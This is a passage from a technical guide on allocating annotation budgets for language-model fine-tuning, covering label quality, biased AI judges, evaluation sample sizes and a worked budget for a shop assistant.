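| 10 | 33% | 83% | 20% |
| 20 | 23% | 86% | 28% |
| 50 | 14% | 89% | 36% |

Buying too few exact labels is the more dangerous mistake. At a price of 5, buying them for a quarter of the items is no better than buying only exact labels, and buying them for a tenth raises the variance by 54%. With no exact labels, the variance becomes infinite. If both AI models rate every message as far too polite, comparisons can show that the lower rating is closer to the truth, but not how far below that rating the truth is.

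The team has to estimate the three $e$ values from a pilot. Dong and colleagues tested their method by measuring how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think" in 5,512 requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. Five people had scored each request for politeness, and GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the guesses. The mixture gave clearly narrower confidence intervals than exact labels alone. However, the pilot used 1,000 fully labelled requests, which did not count towards the budget, to plan the labelling of only 2,000 more. The comparisons also contained no errors, because the researchers computed them from the human scores.

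This theory concerns statistical estimation. It can help a team measure the average quality of its assistant's answers, but it doesn't predict how much training on the labels will improve a language model.

### A few good labels or many cheap ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024) provide more direct evidence about training in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. A correct label cost $1, in an invented currency, and a cheap label from a half-billion-parameter model cost $0.10. They trained the large model on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones.

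| Budget | Best share of cheap labels, in labels | The same share, in money | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 47% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

With a very small budget, the team could not afford enough correct labels to train the model on the task, so it did best with cheap ones. With a larger budget, the model soon learned what it could from the cheap labels, and additional money was better spent on correct ones. At $1,025, the cheap labels already made almost no difference.

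A stronger model needs fewer labels of any kind, which favours buying fewer, better ones. On a test of general knowledge, 256 correct labels were enough to bring out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model knew, but even 1,024 were not always enough for the 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which cheap labels helped it. Today's models are much stronger, so a team whose model already has the skill should probably start with a few hundred careful labels. This advice may not apply to matters of taste, where the model can't already know the right answer.

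A large quantity of preference data doesn't make up for poor quality either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on a family of open reward models, found that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding pairs that people and models had checked together steadily improved the reward model. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part of the checking over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Some of that work was unpaid because members of the research team did it.

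### Ratings and comparisons

A team can also ask people to rate answers one at a time. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to combine thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with pairwise comparisons to find the best few items in a pool. Ratings are usually cheaper and quickly separate good items from bad ones, but they order items of similar quality poorly, and one person's thumbs-up may mean something different from another's. Comparisons are better at ordering close contenders, but many of them are useless until the team knows which items might be among the best.

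Their method therefore tends to use ratings early and comparisons later. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt. Comparing every pair takes 28 judgements. If people instead rate all eight and only three get a thumbs-up, comparing those three brings the total to 11. Goldberger and Rudi tested the approach only in simulation, so it isn't clear how much it would save with real annotators.

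They also warn that ratings make every item's estimated quality more precise without helping to choose between items, because they reveal the average quality of the pool. Knowing the absolute level of quality is useful for other decisions, such as whether the best answer is good enough to use as a demonstration.

Even without ratings, a team rarely needs every comparison. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes a project to rank paintings in groups of 50, with 1,225 possible pairs per group. In a check that used an AI model as the judge, a random half of the pairs produced almost the same ranking as the full set (correlation 0.986).

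### AI judges with biases of their own

When AI judges supply some of the comparisons, the choice of pairs affects how much the judges' biases distort the result. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a judge as a person with an extra preference. If a person picks the first answer with probability $\sigma(w^\top z)$, the judge picks it with probability $\sigma(w^\top z + a^\top u)$. As before, $z$ is the difference between the answers' features and $w$ is what people value. The term $u$ describes what the judge overreacts to, such as length, and $a$ is how strongly it reacts.

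The team has to estimate $w$ and $a$ together, which reduces what each vote reveals about $w$. The information that remains is:

$$I_{\text{eff}} = I_{ww} - I_{wa}\,I_{aa}^{-1}\,I_{aw}$$

Here $I_{ww}$ is the information about people's preferences if the team already knew the judge's bias, $I_{aa}$ is the information about the bias, and $I_{wa}$ and its transpose $I_{aw}$ measure how far the two overlap. Suppose a judge votes on 100 near-ties between a more accurate and a less accurate answer, and may also favor long answers. If the more accurate answer is longer in 50 of the pairs, the votes contain 25 units of information about how much accuracy matters. If it is longer in 75 pairs, they contain 18.75 units, and if it is longer in 90, only 9. If it is always longer, the votes contain none, because a bias toward length would explain them equally well.

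The method, called nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), has four steps:

1. The team takes old comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled, and learns where the judge tends to differ from people.
2. It chooses new pairs for the judge that leave the most information about people's preferences after this correction. As in the work of Han and colleagues, features that affect the policy more get more weight.
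3. It collects the judge's labels on those pairs, and human labels on a separate set.
4. It fits the reward model and the judge's bias to both sets of labels together.

Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users chose between two chatbots' answers. They used 17 AI judges, human budgets of 32 to 512 labels, and judge budgets of 256 to 1,024. They measured regret, which is how far the ideal policy for each reward model falls short of the ideal policy for a reward model trained on many more human labels. On average, regret was 29.1% lower with NAOD than with the same design without the correction for bias. The table shows the reduction in regret, in thousandths.

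| Human labels | 256 judge labels | 512 judge labels | 1,024 judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.10 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 1.73 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| 128 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

NAOD's gain shrinks as the judge budget grows, and usually as the human budget grows too. Once there were 1,024 judge labels, NAOD had no clear advantage over ordinary D-optimal selection at any human budget. NAOD therefore helps most when a team has few judge labels, but these are so cheap that most teams would buy at least 1,024.

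The practical effect was also small. Reward models trained with NAOD predicted 58.27% of held-out human choices, compared with 58.21% without the correction and 58.22% with random pairs. These models had only two features each, so a larger one might benefit more.

Learning the judge's bias can also be expensive. Du and colleagues used 8,575 earlier human labels for this and did not count them in the budgets. At $0.67 each, they would cost about $5,700, compared with $343 for the largest human budget in the table. The correction can make results worse if there are too few earlier comparisons. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels, NAOD did worse than the uncorrected design with 480 earlier comparisons, about the same with 960 and better with 1,920. A team that already has thousands of comparisons labelled by both people and its judge could try the method, but it shouldn't buy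 them for this purpose.

### Sending the hard cases to people

A simpler plan is to let an AI judge label everything and ask people to correct the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a method of this kind at Microsoft:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The team ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. It trusts the labels with the strongest agreement and reverses those with the strongest disagreement.
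3. People label some of the other pairs on which the reward model disagrees with GPT-4o or finds little difference between the answers.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, and the process repeats.

The team ran this on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. The human labels came from the existing datasets, HH-RLHF for conversations and TL;DR for summaries. People's labels covered 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% in TL;DR. After DPO on each set of labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often the trained model beat the SFT model:

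| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6 to 7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6 to 7% human labels on hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels for 100,000 pairs would cost $67,000 at $0.67 each. Labelling 6% of the pairs by hand would cost about $4,000, and GPT-4o's labels would add about $110. The mixture did slightly better than human labels alone, probably because the final reward model smoothed out some of the annotators' mistakes.

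Routing alone raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds of human labels, because the AI labels outnumbered the few human corrections. Xu and colleagues also repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out the AI labels they trusted least, which raised accuracy to 87.7%. Collecting labels in several rounds beat collecting them all at once by up to 4.2 percentage points, but very small rounds brought no clear benefit, and the researchers recommend about two rounds.

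The reported accuracy looks too high for ordinary human data. The reward model matched 89.6% of the human labels in the HH-RLHF test set, while OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The test pairs were probably easier or more consistently labelled, so a team should plan for lower accuracy.

Like AERO, this method can miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o always favours long answers, the reward model learns the same preference, so people never see those labels. Xu and colleagues ask people to check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from the most trusted group. For 100,000 pairs, that is under 100 labels, which would reveal a severe failure but not a moderate bias. Checking several hundred would be a cheap precaution.

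Average accuracy can also hide groups whose preferences the AI judge predicts badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, address this with a method that gives priority to those groups. A small model, Qwen3-4B, labels every comparison for every person, and three larger models give a second opinion. If the small model gives an answer a 90% chance of winning and the larger models average 40%, the expected squared error of the small model's label is:

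$$0.4\,(1-0.9)^2 + 0.6\,(0.9)^2 = 0.49$$

If the larger models also give 90%, the expected error is only 0.09. The method buys true labels where the expected error is large, and gives extra weight to people whose labels are still poor on average and to any group the team wants to favour.

DPO predicted people's preferences better when trained on true labels alone than on AI labels alone. Using true labels for 20% of comparisons and AI labels for the rest closed 75 to 86% of that gap. But the people were synthetic characters with generated preferences, so this is evidence about allocating labels rather than about human disagreement. A team with access to the larger models should also check whether those models' labels would be good enough on their own.

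### When to label the same pair twice

Human labels are noisy too, so a team may need to choose between paying for a second label on the same pair and a first label on a new one. The better choice depends mainly on how often annotators agree and how much a new pair costs.

Suppose the team wants to know whether people prefer longer answers. It records each label as +1 if the annotator picks the longer answer and -1 otherwise, then averages over all pairs. If the preference is slight, the variance of one label is close to 1. With two labels per pair, the pair's average is +1 or -1 when the annotators agree and 0 when they disagree, so its variance is close to $A$, the rate at which they agree. A pair with two labels is therefore worth $1/A$ pairs with one, and the second label is worth $1/A-1$ of a label on a new pair.

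If a label costs $c$ and preparing a new pair costs $f$, the second opinion is the better purchase when:

$$f > c\,\frac{2A-1}{1-A}$$

| Agreement between annotators | Value of a second label, compared with a label on a new pair | Cost of preparing a pair above which the second label wins, at $0.67 per label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | $0 |
| 60% | 0.67 | $0.34 |
| 72.6% | 0.38 | $1.11 |
| 80% | 0.25 | $2.01 |
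| 90% | 0.11 | $5.36 |

When labelers agree 72.6% of the time, as OpenAI's contractors did, a second label on the same pair is worth less than half as much as a label on a new pair. Ordinary prompts and answers cost far less than $1.11 to produce, so a team should normally label new pairs. A second label makes more sense when an expert has spent ten minutes writing the prompt, or when each answer comes from a long, expensive agent run. If labelers agree only 50% of the time, their labels are no better than chance, and the team should fix its guidelines before buying more labels.

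Experiments on other kinds of data also favour spreading labels out. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used datasets of conversations in which several people had labelled the emotion expressed. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 settings tested, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Extra votes on the same item helped, but the second extra vote improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.

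A team that wants several opinions should buy them only where they are needed. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested this on images with simulated annotators. Stopping once an image's label was clear enough let the same budget cover roughly 23 to 50% more images. For preference pairs, a team that wants a majority of three can ask the third annotator only when the first two disagree. At 72.6% agreement, this takes an average of 2.27 labels per pair instead of 3 and gives the same winners.

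All this assumes that the errors are random. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) analyses labels from biased sources in a related problem, predicting a new policy's performance from data collected with an old one. Depending on the bias and the noise, more labels on the same item can keep helping, help only up to a point, or do harm from the start. This matters most for AI judges, whose votes are cheap enough to repeat many times, as Banerjee and colleagues did. After the first few votes, a team would probably learn more from asking a different model or a person.

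## A complete budget worked through

The following project and its prices are invented. An online furniture shop wants to turn an open base model with 8 billion parameters into an assistant for its customers. The shop has $60,000 for human annotation. A demonstration costs $20 and a comparison costs $5, well above crowd rates, because annotators must look up the shop's products and returns policy before writing or judging an answer. Prompts are free because they come from messages customers have already sent. The team will train a reward model on the comparisons and optimise the assistant against it. A separate budget covers computing and staff time.

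### Setting the evaluation money aside

The team should reserve money for the final test before dividing the rest. Otherwise it may spend its last few thousand dollars on more training data and have no good way to tell whether any of the data helped. In the test, people compare the new assistant's answers with those of the shop's current assistant, on prompts that neither has trained on.

If the new assistant wins a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A test of 1,000 comparisons costs $5,000 and has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. An observed win rate of 55% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52 to 58%.

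To find out how small an improvement such a test can detect, the team can use a standard formula given by Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, $\alpha$ is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and $1-\beta$ is the power, or the chance of detecting a real difference. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for $\alpha = 5\%$ and 0.84 for 80% power.

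| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Cost at $5 each | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | $24,500 | 6,570 |
| 53% | 2,180 | $10,900 | 2,920 |
| 54% | 1,230 | $6,150 | 1,640 |
| 55% | 785 | $3,925 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | $980 | 263 |

Detecting a win rate of 52% would take 41% of the budget, which is hard to justify. With 1,000 comparisons, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 54.4%. If the result is 51%, the team can conclude that any difference is probably small, but not that the two assistants are equally good.

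Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the win rate, from which the sample size can be calculated. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgements, which implies a test of about 731 judgements. But the 95% confidence interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%, so it gives almost no information about the sample size needed. It is better to decide in advance how large an improvement would be worth having and calculate the sample size from that. Choosing the test prompts cleverly rarely helps. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the judgements does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is.

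A test of 1,000 comparisons can easily be less precise than the formula implies:

- **Ties.** The formula counts only decisive judgements. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, the smallest win rate the team can reliably detect rises to 55%.
- **Repeated judgements.** If four people judge each of 250 pairs and agree 72.6% of the time, like OpenAI's contractors, the standard error is 2.4 points instead of 1.6. The team should use 1,000 different prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.
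- **Indirect comparisons.** To choose between two candidate models, people should compare them directly. If people instead compare each candidate with the old assistant, the team needs about four times as many judgements in total for the same precision.
- **Many tests.** A team that makes five independent comparisons has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for this and also handles repeated judgements and power calculations.

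These mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Dividing the remaining $55,000

The team starts by allocating 25% of its money for demonstrations and comparisons to SFT. This $13,750 buys 687 demonstrations, and the remaining $41,250 buys 8,250 comparisons.

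| SFT share, in money | Demonstrations | Comparisons | SFT share, in examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 275 | 9,900 | 2.7% |
| 25% | 687 | 8,250 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 1,375 | 5,500 | 20% |
| 57% | 1,571 | 4,714 | 25% |
| 75% | 2,062 | 2,750 | 43% |

The 25% row is a compromise. It provides more than enough comparisons for a reward model to start learning. Demonstrations also make up close to 10% of its examples, the share that largely solved the cold-start problem when Raghavendra and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples. Their usual advice of three preference pairs per demonstration corresponds to the 57% row, but it assumes equal prices, and here each demonstration costs as much as four comparisons. Nobody has tested these exact numbers on a customer-service assistant, so the team should treat the split as a first guess and hold back some of the money.

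### The order of spending

| Step | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 37 | 250 | $1,990 | $1,990 |
| Small-model sweep | Public data | Public data | Computing only | $1,990 |
| First demonstrations | 350 | | $7,000 | $8,990 |
| First round of comparisons | | 2,000 | $10,000 | $18,990 |
| Check | | 200 | $1,000 | $19,990 |
| More demonstrations, if needed | 300 | | $6,000 | $25,990 |
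| Second round and check | | 2,600 | $13,000 | $38,990 |
| Third round | | 3,200 | $16,000 | $54,990 |
| Final test | | 1,000 | $5,000 | $59,990 |

**Pilot.** Two people judge each of 125 pairs, which measures their agreement with a standard error of about four points. The team also learns whether $20 buys a good demonstration. If agreement is near 60%, the team should rewrite the guidelines before buying anything else. It should expect to discard much of the pilot data. According to Nathan Lambert's book on RLHF, buyers of preference data usually throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. The team can lose at most $1,990 at this stage.

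The team should also run the pilot data through its whole training pipeline. In *Lecture 8*, a talk on preference data, Lambert says that even simple preference data needs a robust training recipe. Comparisons go out of date while engineers fix bugs, but demonstrations stay useful because they don't depend on what the current model writes.

**Small-model sweep.** The team trains a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family on public helpfulness data, using the quantities in the 10, 25, 50 and 75% rows above. It adds a run with 2,750 demonstrations and no comparisons. It can use DPO to keep this simple. Based on the runtimes Wang and colleagues report, the computing should cost only a few dollars, so the team can afford to repeat each run three times. The team keeps its plan if 25% falls inside the near-optimal region. Otherwise it moves towards the region's midpoint, perhaps only halfway,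 because the public conversations differ from furniture enquiries.

All the runs should answer the same test questions, so that the team can compare their scores question by question. In an example where two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, Miller says that this pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Miller's own formula gives a reduction of half, so detecting a three-point difference in that example would take about 730 questions, not the 969 stated in the paper.

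The team first buys 350 demonstrations, trains the model on them and reads a sample of its answers to new prompts. If most are usable, the team moves on to comparisons and keeps the money for the other 300 demonstrations in reserve.

In the first round of comparisons, annotators judge 2,000 pairs of responses written by the SFT model. The team trains a reward model on these judgments, optimises the policy against it and saves several versions of the policy during training.

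**Check.** People compare the new policy's answers with the SFT model's on 200 fresh prompts, enough to detect a win rate of 60%, which a first round ought to reach. The same judgements test the reward model. It will score the new policy's answers higher almost every time, because the policy was trained to get high scores from it. If people prefer those answers only half the time, the scores no longer track quality. The check adds little to the total cost because the team can reuse its labels as training data in the next round, as long as later checks use new prompts.

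At this point the team has spent a third of its money and can still change the split substantially. If it doesn't need the other 300 demonstrations, it can spend the $6,000 budgeted for them on 1,200 more comparisons.

**Later rounds.** Each new round uses answers from the latest policy. The team should include a few dozen old pairs in each batch to check whether annotators still judge them the same way, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists drift over time among the common faults of preference data. More labels also allow stronger optimisation, so the team should look for the best stopping point again after every round. Aouad and colleagues derive a rule under which four times as many labels should support 0.7 to 1.4 more nats of KL divergence with best-of-N sampling.

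A supplier may not like this stop-and-start schedule. Lambert's book describes a typical contract as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with the buyer hoping to see clear improvement by week four or five. Teams that aren't ready by then have to keep collecting comparisons from models they don't trust. That contract, one of the smaller ones, is worth about $500,000. A team with $60,000 will have little bargaining power with a large supplier, so it may do better to hire a few annotators directly and have them write demonstrations during the breaks.

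### If demonstrations are cheap

Suppose the shop has thousands of old replies from its own staff, and an editor can check and tidy one for $2. Still spending 25% of the money on demonstrations would buy 6,875, which is probably too many, since the plan has only 8,250 comparisons. With three comparisons per demonstration, SFT would take only 12% of the money, and the team could buy about 3,200 demonstrations and 9,700 comparisons, more of both than in the original plan.

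The sweep matters more at these prices because Wang and colleagues found a narrower near-optimal region in mathematics when demonstrations were the cheaper kind of data. It should still include a run with no comparisons, since SFT alone may now be the best choice.

Cheap demonstrations may also be worse. Before buying thousands, the team should ask people to compare 100 edited staff replies with new answers to the same messages. This costs $500 for the judgements and up to $2,000 for the new answers, which the team can also use as demonstrations. If people strongly prefer the new answers, the staff replies are poor demonstrations, even at $2 each.

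### If a program can check the answers

Now suppose the assistant turns customers' messages into database queries, and a program can check whether each query returns the right records. The team no longer needs comparisons to judge correctness, but it needs prompts with verified answers, which cost $15 each in this example.

The test needs verified answers too, so the team can't afford thousands of questions. It uses 300, which cost $4,500. Sampling several model answers to each question lets the test detect smaller gains. Under the assumptions in Miller's example, a paired test of 300 questions has 80% power to detect a gain of 10.4 points with one answer per question, or 5.5 points with ten.

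The team then samples 16 answers to each of a few dozen prompts from the base model. If most prompts get at least one right answer, 200 demonstrations, costing $4,000, should be enough to teach the format. The team also buys 1,280 training prompts for $19,200, enough for 300 steps of 64 prompts under the earlier assumptions about reuse and difficulty.

| Item | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 300 | $4,500 |
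| Demonstrations | 200 | $4,000 |
| Training prompts with verified answers | 1,280 | $19,200 |
| Left over | | $32,300 |

How the team should spend the remaining $32,300 depends on the length of the answers, because longer answers take more computing to train on. If training took as much computing per prompt as the search agent in *Glasseek*, it would cost about $32,000, and the team would have to count computing in this budget after all. Database queries are short, so training should cost far less. In that case, the team could spend $10,000 on 2,000 comparisons to improve how the assistant explains its results, and keep the rest until it knows whether the model is running out of useful prompts.

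### If the whole budget is $5,000

A 1,000-comparison test would now use up the whole budget. The team can instead set aside $1,000 for 200 comparisons, which will detect only a win rate of about 60% or more. That limit is acceptable because SFT on a base model usually makes an obvious difference.

The team should spend the other $4,000 on 200 demonstrations. Spending only 25% of that money on SFT would buy 50 demonstrations and leave enough for 600 comparisons. Those 650 examples are well below 1,000, the level under which Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT alone did best, and 600 labels are too few to train a useful reward model from scratch. The team should buy the demonstrations in two batches of 100, so it can aim the second batch at whatever the model still gets wrong.

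It can still do some preference training without paying for labels. Lambert's book notes that many newcomers skip human preference data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model. It can then also use the 200 test comparisons to check whether the existing reward model's scores match customers' preferences.

### Signs that the split is wrong

The same symptom can have several causes, some unrelated to how the budget is split. If answers are in the wrong format after preference training, the team should check the SFT model first. If the SFT model also gets the format wrong, the team needs more demonstrations. If the SFT model gets it right, preference training has damaged the format, and more demonstrations probably wouldn't help.

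When the proxy reward rises while the human win rate falls, the cheapest remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which needs no new annotation. New labels help if they cover the answers that the reward model overrated. The worst use of the money would be more comparisons between the original SFT model's answers, because those pairs don't contain the new mistakes.

Reward-model accuracy that stays flat as labels are added is the hardest sign to interpret. It may stay flat partly because the annotators disagree. If two annotators agree on 72.6% of pairs, even a perfect reward model could match a single annotator's labels only 73 to 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs or spread evenly. A reward model at 72% may therefore have little room to improve. Many datasets are noisier than that. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy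 Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%.

The reward model may also be too small. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters learned to predict human preferences from growing shares of a dataset. Its average accuracy was 60.4% with a tenth of the data, 64.8% with three tenths and 64.9% with half. Either the labels or the model could explain why accuracy levelled off, and training a larger model on the same labels would show which.

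If the labels are at fault, cleaning them may be a better use of the money than buying more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a reward model benefited even from pairs that curation had rejected, once the developers swapped the winner and the loser. If the human win rate is still rising, flat reward model accuracy may not matter much. As Lambert points out, reward models learn to predict preferences, which is not the same as producing a good policy.

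If the assistant improves only on the labelled prompts, that suggests the comparisons cover too few kinds of request. For example, the shop's assistant might improve on delivery questions but not on assembly questions. The team can confirm this by collecting 500 comparisons on each kind, though a difference of less than about nine points could easily go undetected. It can fix the problem without a larger budget by spreading the same number of comparisons over more kinds of prompt.

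| Sign | Test that confirms it | Where to move the money |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are in the wrong format after preference training | Read 50 answers each from the base model, the SFT model and the final policy. The SFT model gets the format wrong too. | From comparisons to demonstrations, 100 at a time |
| Proxy reward rises while the human win rate falls | People compare the latest policy with an earlier saved version on 200 new prompts and prefer the earlier one. | Return to the earlier version, then move money from old-model comparisons to comparisons of the latest policy's answers |
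| Reward-model accuracy is flat as labels grow, and accuracy is close to the limit set by annotators' disagreement | Train on a quarter, half and all of the labels, and have two people judge 150 of the same pairs. | From comparisons to demonstrations or new kinds of prompt |
| Reward-model accuracy is flat, but well below that limit | Train a larger reward model on the same labels. Recheck 100 labels that it confidently contradicts. | To computing if the larger model does better, or to checking labels if many of the 100 are wrong |
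| Gains are confined to the labelled prompts | Compare win rates on labelled and unlabelled kinds of prompt, with 500 comparisons on each. | From more comparisons on familiar prompts to comparisons on new kinds |
| More demonstrations no longer help | Train on half of the demonstrations and on all of them, then compare the two models after preference training. | From demonstrations to comparisons |
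| With automatic checking, most prompts give no training signal | Sample 16 answers per prompt and count how many are right. | To demonstrations if nearly all are wrong, or to harder prompts if nearly all are right |
| Two versions of the model seem equally good | Work out the smallest difference that the test could have detected. It is larger than the one that matters. | From training data to evaluation |
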